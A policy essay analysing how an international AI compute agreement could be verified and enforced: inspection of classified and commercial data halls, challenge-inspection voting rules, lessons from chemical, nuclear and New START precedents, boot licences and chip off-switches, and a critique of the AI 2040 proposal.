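Hosts also tend to ask for more protection over time. Tucker reports that within four years after the chemical weapons treaty took effect, member states let hosts copy everything in inspectors' notebooks, laptops and cameras before they left an industrial site. Hosts could also keep recording equipment if they said inspectors had not properly cleared unrelated data from it. American officials drew plant boundaries so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals. If an AI agreement left such details to be settled in practice, access would be most likely to shrink at classified sites.

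### Case one: a national laboratory's supercomputer

Venado, the Los Alamos machine, is fairly easy to inspect because much about it is public. Its location is known, and the laboratory has disclosed that it contains 2,560 Grace Hopper processors, each with one H100-class AI chip. The secrets are mainly the calculations and the data.

With 2,560 chips, Venado would need about two and a half years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. If the cap were that high, a power meter, a count of incoming chips and an agreed allowance could be enough. Under the cap of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose, Venado could break the limit in nine days, so the other side would probably want automated checks on the chips.

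Those checks would have to distinguish AI training from weapons simulations. Scher and colleagues suggest restricting numerical precision to separate AI from other work. Traditional physics simulations often use 64-bit numbers, while AI usually uses 16 bits or fewer, so a monitor might count only low-precision operations. But a laboratory that runs a reasoning model on the same machine would need low precision too. Scher and colleagues would prefer states to keep AI chips and other computers in separate buildings, though they concede that moving them might be more trouble than monitoring them together.

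### Case two: one classified hall in a commercial data centre

Suppose a company runs 20 halls with 5,000 chips each and rents one to an intelligence agency. Inspectors may visit the other 19. The classified hall alone would need about 15 months for the example run. If the company could secretly connect it to the hall next door, or move jobs and chips between the two, inspectors could no longer treat it as a small site.

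The simplest remedy is to treat the wall of the classified hall as the perimeter. The hall would have its own electricity meter and a guarded door, and inspectors would check from outside that no data cable linked it to the other 19 halls. Any line to an outside government network would need a tap or a strict limit on its data rate. The company should plan this before construction, since tracing every cable through a finished data centre would take far longer than building a separate entrance.

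A company that expected an embarrassing inspection might get another hall classified the same day by asking the government to rent it. To guard against this, the agreement could fix the number of classified chips at each commercial site and require notice before any more were added. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and negotiators could apply the same period to a change in a hall's status. Inspectors would then have time for a last full visit, including the logs, before the hall closed to them.

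The middle options work well here because the commercial operator already has records, staff and equipment that don't belong to the intelligence agency. A state that refused even an outside meter would be hard to trust.

### Case three: an intelligence site with undeclared chips

In the third and much harder case, one state suspects that the other has several thousand unlisted AI chips in an intelligence compound. The host admits only that the compound exists. No allowance covers the chips, and there is no meter on the compound's fence.

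Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-class chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. For a compound with a few thousand chips, the accuser may therefore have real evidence but not enough to convince anyone else. Presenting the evidence could also reveal a satellite's abilities or put a source in danger.

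The host could offer partial proof by letting inspectors measure the compound's electricity use. If the compound drew no more than three megawatts, it could power at most 3,000 chips at one kilowatt each, which would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is 12% of the example cap but 12 times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, so the measurement could reassure members of an agreement that used the example cap but alarm members of one that used the lower limit.

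Alternatively, two approved inspectors could look for AI servers with every machine switched off and only its outer case visible. They would not need to see logs or workloads, because any large group of undeclared AI chips would be a violation whatever its use. But an innocent agency might still refuse, since the layout could reveal how it gathered intelligence, and a hostile state could invent suspicions to get such a tour. The host would have reason to offer measurements from outside first, and to allow entry only if those measurements left serious doubt.

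Negotiators could make concealment itself a violation. Scher and colleagues borrow a Cold War rule under which states may not deliberately hide things from one another's national technical means. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found seven such prohibitions in their treaty data, all in agreements between two states. The rule would forbid an agency from disguising a data centre's cooling system, but it would be hard to apply to an agency whose ordinary work depends on concealment.

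Supply-chain tracking would probably help more than the visit. A state can fill a secret compound only with chips that it never declared, smuggled in, or falsely reported as lost or broken. Even a low rate of normal losses could provide cover for false reports. If 0.1% of two million chips went missing every year, the 2,000 lost annually would be enough to fill the compound in two years. Reducing genuine losses would make false reports easier to detect.

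### Would a state share the keys to its military chips?

In the running example, four of five approvers must sign each boot licence, so any two can block it. A company might accept that risk, but a defence ministry would have to consider what would happen if two foreign approvers stopped signing during a war.

If the approvers refused to sign new licences, chips on three-month licences would keep running until those expired. If the refusal began on the first day of a 30-day crisis, and the crisis started at a random point in the licence period, there would be a one in three chance that the licences expired before the crisis ended. Longer licences would lower this risk but give a forbidden run more time. The ministry's opponents could also anticipate the expiry date and plan around it.

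Aarne and Petrie consider an arrangement in which each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding operating licences. They don't expect states to use this veto routinely, but it would give a country that was falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. The leader would see that leverage as a threat, particularly if its armed forces had come to depend on the chips.

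Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation among the methods their agreement might use. An executive council would disable chips if it could not verify compliance. The United States and China would both sit on the council, which would decide by consensus, so neither could lawfully disable the other's military chips on its own. But a rival that stole the necessary keys or found a flaw in the mechanism might disable them without a vote, and military planners would have to prepare for that.

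Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc design the processor that controls another bloc's chips, because that processor handles the licences and a deliberate fault could let its designer restrict the chips unexpectedly. They think one bloc might safely build the tamper-proof enclosure for the other's chips, because it would have no later access through which to exploit a flaw.

A major power therefore seems very unlikely to give foreign approvers a blocking share over chips in weapons, command systems or intelligence work. It might accept one over a hall used only for training new models, since stopping a training run for a month does not leave the country undefended. This arrangement would work only if the trained models could run on chips that the foreign approvers did not control.

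Another option is to let the host release its military chips on its own, but not secretly. Each hall could issue a signed statement every month that its chips remained under the agreed rules. If the host used its override, the statements would stop. A state with 10,000 secret chips would need more than seven months for the example run, so its rivals would learn of the override long before the run finished. They could not stop the chips, but they could begin to respond.

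Enforced limits built into the weapons would be a stronger guarantee than such statements, but Aarne and Petrie list serious unsolved problems. Engineers would have to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip at the start of a war, and rivals would have to confirm this without learning too much about the weapon.

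## Who orders a visit, and what follows a refusal

A right of entry is worth little unless somebody is willing to use it and a refusal has consequences. An AI agreement would have to say who can send a team to a data centre, who judges the host's reasons for refusing entry, and how the other members may respond. Russia and Iran have both shut out inspectors in recent years, and in neither case did the agreed procedures fully restore access.

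### Three kinds of inspectorate

States can inspect one another, set up a new body under the treaty, or give the work to a body that already exists. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the INF Treaty and START. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the OPCW. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the work of verification to the IAEA, which had existed for 11 years.

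Two research teams used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden to count how often states have chosen each arrangement. Both analysed the same 99 verification mechanisms, or separate procedures for checking compliance, from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues trace them to 33 treaties, while *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, lists 31 agreements. Neither team explains the difference, but it does not affect their percentages, which are shares of mechanisms, not treaties.

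In agreements between two states, the states inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In agreements among more than two, states inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty carried out inspections in 26%, and an existing body did so in 21%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that mutual visits are feasible between two states but not among hundreds, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

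The 95% figure probably reflects the practice of Washington and Moscow more than a general rule, because a treaty counts once for each kind of visit and START alone had 12 kinds of inspection. It still suggests what the United States and China might try first. *Introducing Plan A*, which summarises the AI 2040 proposal, describes the two governments sending auditors to chip companies and factories, with both taking part in the audits.

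International bodies carry out only 21% of all the mechanisms but nine of the 13 that deal with challenge inspections. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an inspectorate's credibility matters most when one state accuses another. A simpler reason may be that two states that can already make surprise visits to each other's bases have less need of a special procedure for accusations. The count covers rights written into agreements, not visits that took place.

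Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation for AI, modelled on the OPCW, and advise against giving the job to the IAEA. An existing body would already have offices, legal protections and experience of difficult hosts, but the IAEA's inspectors know uranium rather than chips, and its members' quarrels over Iran could spread to data centres. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests building a new agency gradually from the network of national AI safety institutes. The agency would start by testing models and try out data-centre inspections later.

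### Pay and tenure

A new body could also set its own salaries, which matters because senior AI engineers may earn many times an international inspector's pay. The 300 inspectors needed to visit 500 halls twice a year would cost $39 million annually at $130,000 each, and $300 million at $1 million each. Governments could afford the higher figure, since the chips in the example hall alone would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. An existing organisation would have trouble justifying to its nuclear inspectors a salary about eight times theirs for new colleagues.

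OPCW inspectors may serve for only seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this limit for a loss of expertise. An inspectorate of 300 with the same limit would have to replace about 43 people a year. But some turnover would help. Chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every six to 24 months. An inspector who learned the job seven years ago would be at least three cycles out of date. Renewable contracts with regular retraining seem better than a fixed limit.

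Companies and governments could lend experts to the inspectorate, but Iraq's experience with UNSCOM shows the risk of using inspectors who expect to return to their old employers. An inspector hoping for a job at the company she inspects has a similar conflict of interest. The inspectorate could bar her from taking such a job for a year or two after she leaves, though it might have to pay her during that time.

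### Three ways to start a challenge

Under the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a member state can request a challenge inspection, or the agency's information division can present evidence that leads to one. Either way, a majority of the Executive Council must approve the visit.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection requested by a state goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. This means 31 of the council's 41 members must vote against it, and they may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision.

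The two rules can give opposite results from the same votes. Suppose the accuser and the accused both sit on a council of 41. Of the other 39 members, 15 support the visit, ten oppose it and 14 abstain. A majority rule blocks the visit because 21 votes in favour are needed. The chemical weapons rule allows it because only ten members voted against. Many governments prefer to abstain when two powerful states quarrel, so the choice of rule could decide most cases.

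Majority approval can still work against a state with powerful friends. In June and September 2026, the IAEA's 35-member board condemned Iran's conduct in resolutions that passed with 21 and 23 votes, although Russia and China opposed both. But the board had discussed that conduct for years. A council asked to approve a visit within hours, on secret evidence from one member, might hesitate.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a third method, in which unusual computing activity automatically triggers a visit, so no state has to make an accusation and no council has to vote. The trigger is hard to set. If 200 sites each had a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, inspectors would have to make 730 needless visits a year. Requiring two independent signals, each with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, would reduce this to about seven, but would miss violations that produced only one signal.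 An operator who knew the threshold could also stay just below it.

An automatic trigger would be most useful at declared sites, where instruments are already running. A hidden data centre has no agreed sensors to raise an alarm, though unusual demand on the local power grid might draw attention to it. For such sites, a state or the inspectorate would still have to say publicly that it suspected a violation.

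### An unused right

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, despite repeated accusations. Governments have chosen other procedures. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain invited OPCW experts to its own territory. Ukraine has also invited them, and they found a riot-control agent in samples from the front line.

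Vesti's *Постпред России* reports that in September 2026 Russia's representative to the OPCW complained that the organisation was slow to send experts to Russia, where he said they would find proof of Ukrainian chemical attacks. A state that invites inspectors onto its own territory can show them its evidence without asking anyone to force another country to admit them.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think challenge inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. This fits Syria, which Russia protected, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a patron would need 30 other votes to stop a chemical weapons inspection. But it could retaliate against the accuser and block any punishment afterwards, which would make the request seem pointless.

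An accuser also risks having to reveal how it learned of the site, and the accused may respond with its own challenge. Up to five days can pass between notice and entry, so inspectors might find an empty building and appear to clear a guilty state. The longer states go without making a request, the more the first one will probably look like a hostile act.

An AI agreement could prevent this by making challenge inspections routine. It might require each major state to receive two a year, whether or not anybody suspected it, so that a visit would no longer be an insult. The draft treaty's information division could also help, because the council could act on its analysis without any government having to make the accusation itself.

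### Refusal, delay, dispute and violation

A visit can go wrong in several ways once a team has set out. These problems deserve different responses, but an angry government may treat them all as cheating.

| What happens | Example at a data hall | Who decides under existing treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Guards will not open the gate | Between two states, each judges the other; at the IAEA and OPCW, the governing council |
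| Delay | The team waits 17 hours for an escort | The treaty's deadline, if it has one; otherwise the council judges the excuse |
| Disputed reading | A firmware hash is wrong, and the operator blames a faulty chip | The inspectorate's technical staff, often with outside laboratories |
| Proven violation | Records show a forbidden training run | The council or the members, by vote |

Even a violation that inspectors consider proven goes to a political vote. IAEA inspectors report what they found, but the agency's board decides whether a state has broken its agreement. After the OPCW's investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, its member states voted in April 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

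The IAEA's board may also report a state to the Security Council without proof of a violation, if the agency cannot verify that nuclear material is still in peaceful use. An AI agreement should have a similar rule, because a host that keeps inspectors out of a hall also keeps them from proving what happened inside. The council would then decide only whether inspectors had been able to do their work, which is usually much easier than deciding whether the chips had trained a forbidden model.

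### New START after 2023

New START had no council to make these decisions. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it would not let them resume, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching American bases. The United States replied that its rules did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming.

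After Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, it said it would continue to respect the treaty's limits on warheads and missiles. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but had no court or inspectorate to appeal to. It responded in kind, and by June it had stopped giving Russia regular data on its forces and updates on missile locations, and had revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

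This put some pressure on Russia but also left both sides knowing less. In January 2025 the US State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Inspections would have helped settle the question. The treaty expired in February 2026 with the dispute unresolved.

When two states inspect each other, the natural response to a refusal is to refuse in return. This works best if both value the inspections equally. An AI agreement that relied only on reciprocity would be fragile. If China shut its data halls to American teams, the United States could shut its own to Chinese teams, but then neither would know whether the other was still obeying the cap.

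### Iran, 2025–2026

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

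Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025 but agreed in September on new inspection procedures. Ahmadova (2025) reports in *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material* that inspectors then returned to many undamaged sites, with advance notice. They stopped all field work in February 2026 because of Iran's renewed conflict with Israel and the United States. According to the IAEA (2026), they resumed in early June with a routine inspection of the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

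Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025. The IAEA has therefore lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the nuclear material is. That material includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material.

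Iran argues that war has made its obligations impossible to carry out. In August its nuclear chief demanded an agreed protocol for wartime inspections before any visits to the damaged sites, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not continue while the US president threatened more attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that the IAEA sees no technical or safety reason to stay away and that a state may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

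Iran's concern about inspectors' safety is reasonable, but it does not explain why Iran has not told the IAEA in writing where the uranium is. Iran may fear that any place it names will become a target. It has also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for stronger protection of confidential data. An AI agreement should specify in advance what a state must still report during a war, and to whom, because a government under attack is unlikely to negotiate those terms calmly.

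The IAEA board's rules required it to report Iran to the Security Council after the finding of June 2025, but it held off for more than a year to give Iran another chance. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to make the report. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

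Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal had tried to prevent such vetoes from protecting Iran by including a "snapback" procedure. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a veto could only block that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and in their view six earlier resolutions came back into force the next month.

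Russia does not accept that the sanctions returned. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored the sanctions, although 11 Security Council members voted in favour, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The snapback had changed the legal position without a vote, but governments still had to carry out the sanctions, and two of the most important refused.

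The dispute continued through the autumn. On 19 November the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). In the latest news, from 7 December, Iran's nuclear chief said that there were no IAEA inspectors in the country and that its leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

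### Refusing to renew boot licences

A key split would allow a response unavailable to the Security Council. Like the snapback, this response takes effect unless enough parties agree to prevent it, but it does not depend on other governments to enforce it. If the approvers do nothing, the chips in the example hall stop when their three-month licences run out.

The weakness is that the chips keep running until their licences expire. If an operator refuses inspectors entry on a random day, the licences have an average of 45 days left. An operator who starts the 23-day training run that day has about a 74% chance of finishing before the chips stop.

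Spreading the expiry dates would not solve this. If an equal share of the hall's licences expired each day over the three months, the hall would lose about 1,100 chips a day after a refusal but could still finish the run in about 27 days. With weekly licences spread in the same way, it would complete only about 15% of the run before the last chip stopped.

Approvers also need time to investigate, and the operator's licences may come up for renewal before the inquiry ends. Refusing to renew them would punish an operator who might be innocent, while a normal renewal would let a guilty one run its chips for three more months. The approvers could instead issue one-week licences until the inquiry finished. The operator would get its ordinary licences back if it let the inspectors in. If it kept refusing, it would lose the use of its chips within a week of an adverse decision.

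A government facing this threat would look for ways to bypass the licence check. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, so that an attacker could not bypass the check by disabling a single central switch. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Manufacturers would have to build the blocks into the silicon, so chips already in use could not gain this protection.

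Belfield proposes a slower sanction that needs no off-switch. States whose rules on AI did not meet international standards could not import advanced chips. Many steps in making these chips each depend on one to three companies, so this ban might be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear equipment. But it would leave existing chips running. A state that normally replaced a fifth of its chips each year would lose about that share in the first year, and a state that made its own chips would lose none.

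### False accusations, coercion and hospitals

Approvers can refuse a licence without proof, which makes refusal useful against a state with powerful allies but also easy to abuse. In the running example, two approvers can block renewal, so two allied governments could invent a suspicion, demand a visit on impossible terms and let a competitor's licences expire. If the hall's $3 billion of chips lasted five years, each idle month would waste about $50 million, not counting lost customers.

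Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that abuses the right to demand a challenge inspection may have to pay some of the cost. An AI agreement could go further by requiring approvers who withheld a signature without a valid reason to compensate the operator. A tribunal could order them to sign but could not sign for them, so the agreement might need to let a different group issue an emergency licence after such a ruling. That group would then hold a boot key of its own.

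An approver could coerce a target without accusing it of anything. It could sign on time for years and then, during a trade dispute, hint that the next renewal might be late. The target would find the threat hard to prove. To reduce this danger, approvers could sign the next licences 30 days early unless an inspection dispute was already open. Any delay would then be visible while there was time to resolve it.

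Stopping the whole hall would also harm people outside the dispute. In the example log, 60,000 of its 100,000 chips were answering customers' questions, and some of those customers might be hospitals. Approvers could renew the licences of those chips only, but an operator who secretly moved them to training could finish the forbidden run in about 39 days. Renewal would be safer if inspectors had first limited the speed of the connections between the chips, which makes large training runs impractical. If the host had refused all entry, nobody could confirm those limits, and the approvers would have to choose between risking a forbidden run and cutting off those customers.

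### The missing half of AI 2040

AI 2040 relies on a much harsher threat, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's AI data centres, knowing that the other could retaliate in the same way. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that the plan covers monitoring and destruction at length but barely addresses how the two governments would settle a disagreement. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critique argues that a real agreement should replace such contests with rules, and that without those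 rules neither country would put its economy at a rival's mercy. It also says the two are unlikely to agree on any procedure for breaking a tie.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and had deliberately left governments to handle cases one by one. The team would welcome a better system and might work on one later, but it thinks openness about research and each side's ability to stop the other would already improve on today's situation.

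Friedman answers that the missing rules would stop governments from signing. A country less dependent on AI might start the mutual destruction of data centres because its rival would lose more, or an unstable leader might do so for reasons unrelated to AI. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a dangerous advance in AI gives no clear signal, and experts would probably disagree about it. Friedman adds that making data centres vulnerable does not necessarily make relations stable. The plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and Friedman objects that it treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with their own interests.

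The critics are right that the lack of a tie-breaker is a serious gap, and this is mostly conceded in the reply. But two rivals may not need one if they agree beforehand on what happens during a dispute. They could decide that after 24 hours without access, the hall goes onto weekly licences and training there stops until inspectors get in. The two sides would then have to agree only that inspectors had been kept out, which a camera outside the gate could usually show, and neither would have to accept the other's judgement about what the chips had been doing.
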